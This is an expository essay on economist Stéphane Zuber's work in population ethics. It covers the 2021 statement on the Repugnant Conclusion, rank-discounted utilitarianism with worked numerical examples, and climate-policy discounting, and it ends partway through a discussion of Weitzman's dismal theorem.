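# Stéphane Zuber on population ethics, the Repugnant Conclusion and catastrophic risk

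## Zuber's work and the 2021 statement on the Repugnant Conclusion

Stéphane Zuber is a French welfare economist who studies how to compare policies that change how well future people live, how unequal they are, and how many of them exist. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of April 2026, he received a master's-level degree in philosophy from the Sorbonne and a postgraduate diploma in economics from the École normale supérieure, both in 2003, and a doctorate in economics from Toulouse in 2007. After three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Louvain in Belgium, he joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2011. He became a research director there in 2018 and has headed the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne, an economics laboratory in Paris, since 2024. He is the sole author of five of the 38 journal articles on the CV. He usually works with Geir Asheim of Oslo on rules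 for ranking populations, Marc Fleurbaey on risk and inequality, Dean Spears on the foundations of utilitarianism, and Aurélie Méjean on climate models.

### Ranking populations of different sizes

Population ethics is about how to rank populations that may differ in size as well as in how well people live. Much of welfare economics avoids the question by holding the population fixed, but that is hard to do when evaluating climate policy. Asheim and Zuber (2014) point out in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* that extreme warming could leave the earth unable to support anything like its present population, so that a great many people who would otherwise have lived never will. Anyone evaluating a carbon tax has to decide how much, if at all, that loss matters.

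An answer takes the form of a social welfare order, a rule that ranks all possible distributions of lifetime well-being from better to worse. The rule must be able to compare any two distributions, and if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. A single number represents each person's lifetime well-being. Zero represents a neutral life, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) define in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* as one that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. A life above zero is worth living, and a life below zero is not.

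Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's well-being. Average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed critical level, c, from each person's well-being before adding, so a population with well-being levels x₁, …, xₙ has the value Σ(xᵢ − c). Adding one person at the critical level, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which c is zero. Under average utilitarianism, the critical level is not fixed but equals the current average. Economists often transform well-being before adding it up, so that gains to the badly off count for more, but the difficulties below remain.

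Total utilitarianism ranks 5,001 people at well-being 1, each with a life barely worth living, above 100 people at well-being 50, because the first group's total well-being is 5,001 and the second's is 5,000. More generally, for any n people at a high level y, and any positive level z however small, a population of more than n × y / z people at z has a larger total. The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

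Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because it ranks an average well-being of 50 above an average of 1. It has a different defect, which Sakamoto (2025) illustrates in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* with ten people at well-being 10. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is not worth living, lowers it only to 9. The average view therefore ranks adding the bad life above adding the hundred worthwhile ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Sadistic Conclusion.

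A critical level above zero looks like a better repair. Set c at 5, and each of the 5,001 people at well-being 1 now counts as −4, so the large population loses to the small one by a wide margin. But the same subtraction applies to everybody with a life worth living and a well-being below 5. Compare 1,000 people in misery at −50 with 55,001 people at 4:

| Population | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
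|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 4,500 |
| 5,001 people at 1 | 5,001 | 1 | −20,004 |
| 1,000 people at −50 | −50,000 | −50 | −55,000 |
| 55,001 people at 4 | 220,004 | 4 | −55,001 |

The critical-level rule ranks the 55,001 worthwhile lives below the 1,000 miserable ones. This is an instance of the Very Sadistic Conclusion, which says that for any population of terrible lives, some large enough population of lives worth living is worse. The critical level also doesn't fully avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. At well-being 6 each person contributes 1, so 4,501 such people outrank the 100 at 50, a result Asheim and Zuber discuss as the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. They trace both the repugnant and the very sadistic results to the unbounded importance these rules give to adding people at a given level. Because each extra life at a given level always changes the total by the same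 amount, enough lives at 1 will outweigh anything when each adds value, and enough lives at 4 will be worse than anything when each subtracts it.

Some economists would accept the Sadistic Conclusion. In *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, Subramanian argues that it may threaten critical-level utilitarianism less than it appears to. Far more work has gone into avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. In the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion*, Ryberg (2019) describes the "cardinal philosophical task" of population ethics as answering the field's questions without accepting that conclusion.

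### What the 29 signatories agreed on

Two years after that entry, 29 philosophers, economists and others proposed to demote the task. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a five-page statement in the journal *Utilitas*, grant that the conclusion did much to get population ethics started. They think it now gets too much attention, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. They agree on three claims:

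1. If an approach to population ethics implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that alone does not show the approach to be inadequate. Avoidance is not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate theory.
2. Many plausible principles imply the conclusion, and this is no reason to doubt that ethics and value theory exist or make sense.
3. Other properties of a social welfare order matter too, and they may turn out to be decisive.

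The signatories limit this claim with four disclaimers. They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, total utilitarianism or any other approach. They take no side on population policy and make no claim about the effects of population growth on sustainability or anything else. They deny only that a theory needs to avoid the conclusion, and leave open whether avoiding it is desirable. They also do not say whether the conclusion, or the idea of a life worth living, is well defined.

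The statement therefore rejects the argument that a rule should be discarded simply because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A person can accept all three claims and still think that repugnance counts heavily against a theory.

Zuber's name comes first because the authors are listed in reverse alphabetical order, from Zuber to Asheim, so its position is not evidence that he led the project. Spears is the corresponding author. Zuber does seem to have played a large part, since CPLB's *Mark Budolfson leads 29-author statement on the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), a news item from Rutgers University, credits Budolfson, Spears, Johan Gustafsson and Zuber with leading the project together. Fleurbaey also signed, as did several people prominent in effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with given resources, including Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves.

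### Five ways of getting there

The signatories disagree about why the three claims hold. Each accepts at least one of five arguments, and some reject one or more of the others.

One argument is that the feeling of repugnance is unreliable. People have a poor grasp of very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small amounts of value. They may also ask which population they would rather belong to instead of which is better, or imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Much of this comes from *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008). Huemer holds that the Repugnant Conclusion is true and that the opposition to it rests on a bare appeal to intuition.

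The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, a signatory who also accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, uses cases to try to remove the intuition against it. In his *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020), the small happy population is ten billion people who use up the earth's resources and bring sentient life to a pleasant end. The large one is billions of billions of people living modestly for millions of years. Many readers will hesitate when the choice is put that way. In another case, the happy population is ten billion contented blue whales, and the barely worthwhile lives are ordinary human ones, spent a third asleep, a third anxious or grieving and a third quite happy.

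The point about large numbers seems the weakest part of this debunking. Sakamoto notes that total utilitarianism already ranks 101 people at well-being 1 above 10 people at well-being 10, and nobody has trouble picturing 101 people. If that ranking also looks wrong, the size of the numbers cannot be the explanation. But Sakamoto describes well-being 1 as barely surviving in poverty, and a reader could easily take such a life to be worse than neutral, so the small example does not remove the worry that we misjudge the lives themselves.

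Impossibility theorems provide another argument. Each proves that no rule can satisfy every condition on some list of attractive ones, so at least one condition must be rejected. If avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is the least secure condition, the theorem becomes an argument for accepting that conclusion. Tännsjö gives an informal version, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose 100 people have a welfare level of 50. They all rise to 51, and 100 people are added at 10. The original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement. Next, everyone is moved to 31. The better-off half lose 20 each and the worse-off half gain 21 each, so the total, the average and equality all increase. These 200 people then rise to 32, another 200 are added at 4, and everyone is moved to 19. Each round looks like an improvement, and after enough rounds there is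 an enormous population with welfare just above zero.

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion must reject one of the steps that lead to it. Average utilitarians reject the additions of people, because these lower the average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, which sets out a similar chain, notes that it requires full comparability and can break if some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others. The signatories who take this route add that even average utilitarianism has an equally repugnant implication when comparing additions to an existing population, a result that Spears and Budolfson have generalised in a theorem. The proofs show only that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires giving up another condition, and leave open which condition should be rejected.

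The remaining arguments do not depend on the conclusion being true. Some signatories point out that it assumes populations can grow without limit. In the choices governments face, a rule that implies the conclusion may give the same advice as one that avoids it, and advice in real cases may matter more for choosing a theory than verdicts about impossible ones. Whether the advice coincides is partly an empirical question that has to be checked for each policy.

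Others doubt that the Repugnant Conclusion has a definite meaning. It requires a notion of a life worth living that is fixed before any ranking of populations. That notion may be unclear outside a particular context, or it may depend on the ranking itself, if one needs the full ranking to say which extra lives improve a population. In either case, "barely worth living" could not be used to test the ranking.

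Finally, some approaches judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Suppose the small and large populations have no members in common, and a life barely worth living is the best life open to each person in the large one. On a person-affecting view, there may then be no reason to prefer the small population. This would make the large population at least as good as the small one, which is slightly weaker than Parfit's claim that it is better.

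These arguments conflict. The Repugnant Conclusion cannot be both true and too ill-defined to assess, and a committed person-affecting theorist will not accept that the additions in Tännsjö's chain are improvements merely because the newcomers are glad to exist. The agreement covers only one negative claim about method, which people with incompatible theories can all accept. This makes the claim harder to dismiss as the product of one school, but it also means that the statement gives little guidance on what should replace the old test.

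### Parfit's late remark, and Asheim and Zuber's "escape"

The statement ends by citing Parfit in its support. In a 2017 article he called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", because one cannot reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". His point was about how to argue, and Zuber and colleagues concede that he might never have agreed with their three claims. An earlier concession, which Tännsjö quotes, was also limited. Writing after *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allowed that believing a vast population of barely worthwhile lives to be better would be "less repugnant" if the best things in life survived in it, thinly spread, but he did not say that the repugnance would disappear.

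Seven years before signing the statement, Asheim and Zuber published a paper on escaping the Repugnant Conclusion through rank-discounted utilitarianism, a weighted sum of well-being in which the worst-off person counts most. Because of the statement's disclaimer about desirability, signing it did not contradict that work. One can want a theory to avoid the conclusion, and build one that does, without thinking that failing to avoid it rules a theory out.

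The 2014 paper's argument is also more careful than its title suggests. Asheim and Zuber derive their rule from seven axioms, and avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion is not among them. The crucial axiom is weaker and requires, roughly, that whenever one population is better than another, there is some level of well-being at which arbitrarily large populations, with everyone at that level, rank between the two. Because Asheim and Zuber signed the 2021 statement, they can no longer say that total utilitarianism fails simply because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and the case for their own rule has to rest on its other properties as well.

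### Reception

Within days, according to CPLB, the statement was the most downloaded paper in *Utilitas*, and the Cambridge researcher Simon Beard had called it "epoch-defining". One reader in an online discussion agreed with every claim in it but thought that no journal would have published it without so many distinguished names. This critic pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, and that thirty equally prominent scholars might be willing to sign a statement saying the opposite. The critic added that a junior researcher with a good idea about the Repugnant Conclusion might drop it on being told that the experts had moved on. Other readers complained that the paper offered no new argument and no positive programme.

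Spears replied that the paper does more than ask for a shift of attention. Its first claim is a substantive position in population ethics that much of the literature had assumed to be false. He added that collaborative statements on method are common in medicine and climate research, and that population ethics has always drawn in economists, who are more used to writing jointly. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the paper is only a petition. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about novelty, since the five arguments mostly summarize earlier work, as the paper's references show. The signatures are good evidence that serious people hold the view, but they don't show what share of the field does.

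Many researchers have kept looking for ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Sakamoto cites the statement, takes no position on whether a theory should avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, and then proves that a rule can avoid both while satisfying several standard axioms. But his rule also implies, oddly, that adding one neutral life to a thriving population can cause a large loss, while every neutral life after that makes no difference.

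Some months after the statement appeared, Bossert and colleagues still treated avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a well-established aim that a substantial number of scholars endorse. They reason that a rule implying the conclusion lets mass poverty substitute for quality of life. One of them, Susumu Cato, had signed the *Utilitas* paper, which is consistent with this position for the same reason that Asheim and Zuber's signatures are consistent with theirs.

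The economist John Quiggin makes a fuller case against the conclusion in a blog post, *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023). He criticises Parfit and also MacAskill's longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, but he does not address the statement's arguments one by one. For Quiggin, utilitarianism is a theory of how a community should share resources among its members, each with equal weight. A child who is born counts like everyone else, but he calls it "nonsensical" to add something for a child who is never born, because there is nobody to weigh. He therefore holds that a smaller community is the right choice when everyone in it would be better off than everyone in the larger one. He concludes that society should maximise average well-being, and supports this with a thought experiment in which people choose a social order without knowing which of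 its members they will be, and those who never exist take no part.

This is a good argument against the idea that a society owes it to possible people to create them, but it proves less than Quiggin wants. His example covers cases where the larger population is worse for everyone. Average utilitarianism also counts against adding a person at 40 to a population at 50 when nobody loses anything, and it ranks Sakamoto's one bad life above a hundred worthwhile ones. The argument doesn't contradict the statement's first claim either, because Quiggin rejects total utilitarianism on the basis of whom he thinks a society should count, and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as a result. To restore avoidance as a requirement, somebody would have to show that the intuition against the conclusion is enough to reject a theory on its own. When a reader asked why the better-off should count as much as the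 afflicted, Quiggin replied that averages weighted by rank would be fine too.

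## Counting people by rank: a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion

Asheim and Zuber's rule also weights people by rank, but it adds up the weighted amounts instead of averaging them. Line up everyone in a population from worst off to best off, and write xᵣ for the well-being of the person at rank r, with the worst-off person at rank 1. The value of the population is

Σ βʳ (u(xᵣ) − u(c)),

where the sum runs over all the ranks. The rank discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, so each person's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. The rule first transforms well-being with an increasing function, u. The number c, which is zero or higher, is a critical-level parameter. A person's weight depends only on their place in the line, so swapping two people's lives changes nothing.

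### The seven axioms

Asheim and Zuber prove that rules of this form, and no others, satisfy seven axioms:

1. Order. The rule is a social welfare order.
2. Continuity. Among populations of the same size, small changes in well-being do not cause jumps in the ranking.
3. Suppes–Sen. If two populations have the same size, and one is at least as well off at every rank and better off at some rank, it is better.
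4. Existence independence of the best off. Adding the same person to two populations of equal size does not change their ranking, provided that this person is at least as well off as everyone in both.
5. Existence independence of the worst off. The same holds for a person who is no better off than anyone in either population, and here the two may differ in size.
6. Existence of a critical level. For populations of some given size, adding a person at c makes no difference if nobody is above c.
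7. Existence of egalitarian equivalence. This is the crucial axiom: between a better and a worse population there is always room for arbitrarily large ones with everyone at some single level z.

The first three axioms make it possible to score populations of any fixed size. Axiom 4 implies that the weight at a given rank does not depend on how many people rank above it. Axiom 5 implies that moving up one rank always multiplies the weight by the same number, β. But the first six axioms do not require β to be below 1, since critical-level utilitarianism, where β equals 1, satisfies them all.

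The seventh axiom rules out a β of 1, because a large enough group of people at a level z below c would then be worse than any given population and could not stay ranked between two others. If β is below 1, the weights never add up to more than β/(1 − β), so people at z, however many there are, can add or subtract at most β/(1 − β) times the difference between u(z) and u(c). The axiom alone is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since a contrived rule that follows average utilitarianism for odd-sized populations and total utilitarianism for even-sized ones also satisfies the axiom.

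As β nears 1, the weights even out and the ranking approaches critical-level utilitarianism. It approaches a form of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, as β nears 0. Leximin compares the worst-off person in each population, then the second worst off if those two tie, and so on. If the smaller population runs out while the two are still tied, the extra people in the larger one count in its favour when their wellbeing is above c. Increasing the population size has a similar effect to lowering β. If k identical copies replace each person and β stays fixed, the ranking approaches leximin as k grows.

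### A worked example

Let β be 0.99, u(x) = x and c = 0. The weights are 0.99, 0.9801 and so on, and their sum stays below 99 however many people there are. A hundred people at 50 have a combined weight of about 62.8 and score about 3,138. Any number of people at 1 scores below 99, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Within limits, a larger population can still make up for lower wellbeing. 465 people at 32 score higher than the hundred at 50, though no number of people at 31 can.

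If one person at 20 joins the hundred, the newcomer takes rank 1 and contributes 19.8. Everyone else moves one place further from the bottom and loses 1% of their weight, which lowers the score by 31.4. The score therefore falls by about 11.6, although nobody's life has become worse and the newcomer's life is well worth living. This violates the Mere Addition Principle, under which adding a life worth living never makes a population worse.

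The newcomer would need a well-being of about 31.7 for the addition to be neutral, even though c is zero. With ten people at 50, a newcomer would need 4.8, and with a thousand people it would be almost 50. So c is the real critical level only when nobody is above it. Otherwise the critical level lies between c and the well-being of the best-off person.

Because rank-discounting violates Mere Addition, it also faces an objection raised against average utilitarianism. Adding one person at −1 to the hundred lowers the score by about 32, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it by about 1,927. Rank-discounting therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion in this case. It avoids the Very Sadistic Conclusion because worthwhile lives, however many, can lower the score only by a limited amount, and some populations of terrible lives lower it by more.

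### How it compares with the alternatives

Asheim and Zuber test five kinds of rule against nine conditions from the literature. Rank-discounting meets every condition except Mere Addition. Of the five, only total utilitarianism meets Mere Addition, but it implies the Repugnant Conclusion and its weak form. It also violates the Strong Quality Addition Principle, which requires that some group of good lives be better to add, whoever else exists, than any larger number of lives at some lower positive level.

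Critical-level utilitarianism with c above zero fails four conditions. It implies the Weak Repugnant and Very Sadistic Conclusions, and it violates Mere Addition and the Weak Non-Sadism Condition, which requires that, for some number of terrible enough lives, adding them is always worse than adding any number of lives worth living. Average utilitarianism fails five, including the requirement that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse. Leximin fails only two, Mere Addition and avoidance of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, but the second failure is extreme. It ranks one person alone at 2 above a billion people at 100 and one at 1. Asheim and Zuber think, plausibly, that this disqualifies leximin.

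All five rules can satisfy the remaining condition, that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. Rank-discounting satisfies it only if u does not curve upwards too steeply. To satisfy Weak Non-Sadism, it also needs a u with an upper limit, which u(x) = x in the worked example does not have. The comparison leaves out the plain Sadistic Conclusion, so the eight passes make rank-discounting look slightly better than it is.

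In a simple model, a planner chooses the population size and divides a fixed stock of goods equally among the people. Average utilitarianism and leximin recommend a population of one. For a standard form of u with inequality aversion of 2 and c at zero, total utilitarianism gives each person twice the consumption needed for a neutral life. Rank-discounting gives each person more than that, so it recommends fewer people.

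### People whom a choice does not affect

Under rank-discounting, whether adding the person at 20 is good depends on how many people at 50 exist elsewhere, even if they will never hear of the newcomer. Rank-discounting therefore violates existence independence, the principle that people who exist in both outcomes with the same well-being should not affect how the outcomes are ranked. Total and critical-level utilitarianism satisfy this principle, and Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that several results on risk also point towards additive rules of this kind.

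Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, openly accept this drawback. Someone evaluating a local population policy would have to consider the well-being of the dead and the population policies people will adopt in the far future. Axiom 5 reduces this burden somewhat, because unaffected people who are worse off than everyone affected drop out of the comparison, and many past lives were poor by present standards. Future people are the bigger difficulty, since many of them may be better off than we are and nobody knows how many there will be.

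### What value should β have?

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, base an argument about β on this dependence. They imagine adding a typical professor in a rich country, whom they place at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime well-being today. This lowers the weight of the roughly 182 million people who are better off than the professor, so it makes the world worse unless β is very close to 1. β must exceed 0.99999995 if those people are just 1.0001 times as well off as the professor, and must reach 0.999999999 if they are a little over six times as well off.

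With β that high, the rule behaves much like total utilitarianism for small populations. If β is 0.99999995, a population of about 1,026,000 people with welfare 0.01 is better under the rule than one of a hundred people with welfare 100. Total utilitarianism would require just over a million people. Spears and Stefánsson conclude that anyone who rejects total utilitarianism as repugnant should find this result repugnant too.

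But Parfit's version starts with ten billion excellent lives rather than a hundred. At either value of β, ten billion people at 100 are better than any number at 99, let alone at 0.01. The argument becomes stronger if the future is large. Spears and Stefánsson leave future people out of this calculation for simplicity, though elsewhere in the paper they use ten trillion as the number of people who will ever live. If ten trillion people were six times as well off as the professor, the lowest acceptable β would be so close to 1 that about 11 trillion people at 0.1 would be better than ten billion at 100.

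So anyone who expects a future like that and thinks adding the professor is no loss cannot rely on rank-discounting to avoid Parfit's conclusion at the scale he described. A defender of rank-discounting could choose a lower β, but would then have to say that adding someone with a better life than almost everyone now alive makes the world worse.

### Does every plausible rule imply the Repugnant Conclusion?

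Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that counting people by rank still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The usual definition of that conclusion compares two complete populations. They think it should also cover choices about which lives to add to an unaffected population, since every real choice is of that kind.

In one of their examples, ten people at a welfare level of −10 exist whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at 0.000001. Average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000 because they bring the average closer to zero. Their main theorem generalises the example to every impartial ordering that satisfies a condition they call Aggregation, under which a small group stops mattering once enough other people exist. Given a mild assumption about lives worth living, every such ordering implies even a "very repugnant"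 version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which terrible lives accompany the barely worthwhile ones.

This theorem does not apply to rank-discounting, which violates Aggregation because the worst-off people keep their weight however many others there are. In the example, rank-discounting favours the ten people at 9. It also does not, in general, imply the Repugnant Conclusion under the broader definition, as the Strong Quality Addition result shows. With β at 0.99, adding a hundred people at 50 is better than adding any larger number at 1, whoever else exists.

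A further proposition, about an "extended very repugnant conclusion", does apply to rank-discounting. It allows the tiny benefits to go to existing people as well as new ones, with at most one benefit each. Suppose 700 people live in misery, at a welfare level of −50.1. One option is to create a hundred people at 100 and leave the 700 as they are. The other is to create a hundred people at −50 and raise each of the 700 by 0.1. With β at 0.99, rank-discounting ranks the second option higher. Total utilitarianism does too, but only if there are more than 150,000 existing people in misery.

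Spears and Budolfson say this version differs little from the earlier ones, but the difference seems important. Here the benefits go to the most miserable people in existence, and the reason for weighting by rank is to help them first. Even so, creating a hundred miserable lives when a hundred excellent ones are possible is a very bad result, and a defender of rank-discounting has to accept it. Spears and Budolfson use this result to argue against the old test, not against this rule, which they say may turn out to be the best one.

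Budolfson and Spears object more directly that denying a condition like Aggregation lets a tiny fraction of the population matter more than the vast majority. With β at 0.99, the worst-off 69 people carry at least half of the total weight, even in a population of billions.

### The defence in the handbook chapter

Asheim and Zuber reply that the alternatives are worse. Their chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (Asheim and Zuber 2022) starts from a dilemma that Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden described in 2010. Utilitarian rules, including those that give extra weight to the badly off, lead to a "tyranny of aggregation", in which tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst off. Rules based only on the welfare of the worst-off person lead to a "tyranny of non-aggregation", in which a small gain to that person justifies sacrifices by any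 number of others.

Given some basic axioms, Asheim and Zuber show that no rule avoids both if it also satisfies replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two populations to stay the same when everyone in both is copied the same number of times. They give up replication invariance. With β at 0.99, for example, one person at 0 and one at 21 rank above two people at 10, but a hundred people at 0 and a hundred at 21 rank below two hundred at 10. Whether that reversal is acceptable depends on whether the number of people in poverty matters, or only their share of the population.

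The chapter also shows that the exact formula matters less than the 2014 paper might suggest. Among rules that add up well-being above a critical level with fixed weights for each rank, a rule avoids the Repugnant, Very Sadistic and Reverse Repugnant Conclusions if and only if the second-worst-off person has some weight and the weights have a finite sum. Weights that fall in equal steps to zero would meet both conditions, but then nobody above a certain rank would count at all.

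Asheim and Zuber acknowledge a weakness in this defence. A slight gain to one worst-off person can outweigh large losses to many better-off people if enough others rank between them. With β at 0.99 and a thousand people in between, a gain of 1 at the bottom outweighs a loss of 200 for each of any number of people at the top. The rule avoids the tyranny of non-aggregation as the chapter defines it, but this result comes uncomfortably close to it. A higher β only raises the number of people needed in between.

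### Infinitely many generations

Zuber and Asheim first proposed rank-discounting in *Justifying social discounting* (2012), as a rule for weighting generations rather than individuals. Spears and Budolfson point out that Zuber and Asheim's argument for it did not refer to the Repugnant Conclusion. Economists commonly give each generation less weight than the one before, so people living centuries from now hardly count. If every generation is better off than the last, rank-discounting produces the same weights, because ranking generations by well-being puts them in order of date. But if climate change makes a later generation the worst off, rank-discounting gives that generation the most weight.

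The rule also falls between undiscounted utilitarianism and leximin on sacrifices for the future. Suppose all generations are equally well off, and the present one can give up some well-being to provide a small, equal benefit to every later one. Undiscounted utilitarianism favours the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, while leximin never does. If there are infinitely many generations, u(x) = x, and β = 0.99 per generation, rank-discounting favours the sacrifice when the present generation loses less than 99 times what each later generation gains.

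Having infinitely many generations creates a problem for impartiality, however. If the generations' well-being is (0, 1, 0, 1, …), raising a single 0 to 1 is an improvement, because one generation gains and none loses. But the new stream still contains infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so it is a reordering of the old one. Strong anonymity, the requirement that no reordering of generations matters, therefore implies that the two streams are equally good, so no rule can satisfy it and also count every gain as an improvement.

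Zuber and Asheim keep strong anonymity. In the stream above, the 0s fill every rank (1, 2, 3 and so on), so the 1s never get one. Raising one 0 still leaves infinitely many 0s, so the stream's value does not change. In general, a generation has no weight if infinitely many others are worse off. This is an extreme case of what happens in finite populations, where a person's weight shrinks towards zero as the number of worse-off people grows.

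Their later work keeps to impartial criteria. In 2013 Asheim and Zuber proposed a version of leximin for infinite streams that is complete and strongly anonymous, and in 2022, with the economist Kohei Kamaga, they studied how much sensitivity to gains strong anonymity allows. The example shows that no strongly anonymous criterion can be fully sensitive to gains. In any finite population, rank-discounting counts every gain, although it may give some very little weight.

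## Risk, inequality and the discount rate

Rank-discounting gives later generations less weight when they are better off. Economists who evaluate climate policy usually get a similar effect from a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the value of future consumption relative to consumption today. Small differences in this rate compound. In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) calculate that at 1.4% a year, the rate in the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, a dollar invested today must return $4.02 in a hundred years to be worthwhile. At 2.7% it must return $14.36, and at about 5.5%, the rate recommended by the American economist William Nordhaus, roughly $211.

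### The Ramsey formula

Most analyses start from a formula that goes back to the British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption. Pure time preference, δ, gives future well-being less weight only because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible", and many economists who use a small positive δ now justify it by the chance that future people will not exist. Inequality aversion, η, is how fast the social value of an extra unit of consumption falls as a person gets richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. If δ is 0, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 3%.

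The two terms raise separate ethical questions. In *Discounting and Intergenerational Ethics*, Zuber and Fleurbaey link δ to treating all generations equally and η to giving priority to the worse off. Someone who completely rejects pure time preference can still discount at 3% because they expect the beneficiaries to be richer.

But economists have interpreted η as people's aversion to risk, as society's aversion to inequality, and as willingness to move consumption between dates. Discounted utilitarianism, the criterion behind the formula, uses the same number for all three, even though someone could be comfortable gambling with their own income and strongly opposed to inequality between people.

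### Finding an equal level in each future

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, separate risk from inequality by evaluating each possible future before averaging over them. For each future they find the equally distributed equivalent: the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. They then take the expected value of that level. In symbols, the equal equivalent is

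E = h⁻¹( (1/n) Σ h(wᵢ) ),

where wᵢ is the well-being of person i, n is the number of people in all generations, and h is an increasing function that flattens out, so that gains to the badly off count for more. The scale for well-being already reflects people's own attitudes to risk, which means that each person prefers whichever gamble offers the higher expected well-being.

If h(w) = −1/w, a future with one person at 20 and another at 80 has an average of 50 but an equal equivalent of only 32. Consider two policies that each depend on a coin toss. Under the first, both people end up at 20 or both at 80. Under the second, one gets 20 and the other 80, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person faces the same gamble under both policies, so utilitarianism is indifferent. The equal equivalent under the first policy is either 20 or 80, with an expected value of 50, while under the second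 it is 32 however the coin lands. The criterion therefore prefers the first policy. It adds no aversion to risk beyond people's own, and it treats inequality as bad wherever it actually occurs.

Fleurbaey and Zuber derive the criterion from five axioms. The first is that society maximises an expected value. The second is that transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, whoever they are. The third is that, when there is no risk, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement. The fourth is that, when everyone has the same fate as everyone else in every possible future, society follows their common preference between gambles. The fifth is that, when there is no risk and the population is the same, the ranking does not depend on people whom the choice does not affect.

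These axioms leave the value of population size open. A future with n people has the value aₙE + bₙ, where aₙ and bₙ can depend on n. Fleurbaey and Zuber give special attention to the form aₙ(E − c₀), where aₙ rises less than proportionally with population size. If c₀ is zero and aₙ has an upper limit, the criterion avoids both the Repugnant and the Very Sadistic Conclusion.

### What happens to the Ramsey formula

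Let ρ be people's aversion to risk in consumption and ε the extra aversion to inequality in well-being that comes from h. For standard functional forms with ρ below 1, the η in the Ramsey formula becomes

η = ρ + ε(1 − ρ).

If ρ is 0.5 and growth is 2% a year, a utilitarian, whose ε is zero, discounts at 1%. Someone with an ε of 2 has an η of 1.5 and discounts at 3%. So caring more about equality means doing less for the future if the future beneficiary is richer than the person who pays.

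Population size can also affect the discount rate under the new criterion. Under total and critical-level utilitarianism, neither population size nor the critical level affects it. The new criterion usually gives a person's well-being less weight in a larger population, and people born far in the future exist only if humanity has lasted long enough for the total number of people to be large, which is a reason to discount benefits to them more. If aₙ is the square root of n, and the number of people who have ever lived grows by 1% a year, the discount rate rises by about half a percentage point. *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2013) finds that average utilitarianism adds roughly the whole population growth rate to the discount rate.

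The remaining terms depend on how a beneficiary's fortunes are correlated with everyone else's. A benefit raises the equal equivalent more when the recipient is badly off and society is doing well. These terms can overturn one of the best-known results about catastrophic climate change.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the usual calculation fails if disastrous declines in consumption are likely enough. He assumed a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of a decline falls only slowly as the decline gets more extreme. As consumption approaches its minimum, the value of one more unit grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of a unit of future consumption becomes infinite. The discount rate then approaches −100%, which implies that society should give absolute priority to the future.

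Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that the fat tail is unnecessary, because some chance of people falling to a subsistence level where an extra unit has infinite value is enough. They think the infinite value is the weak point, since an ordinary utility function can give a finite value at subsistence.

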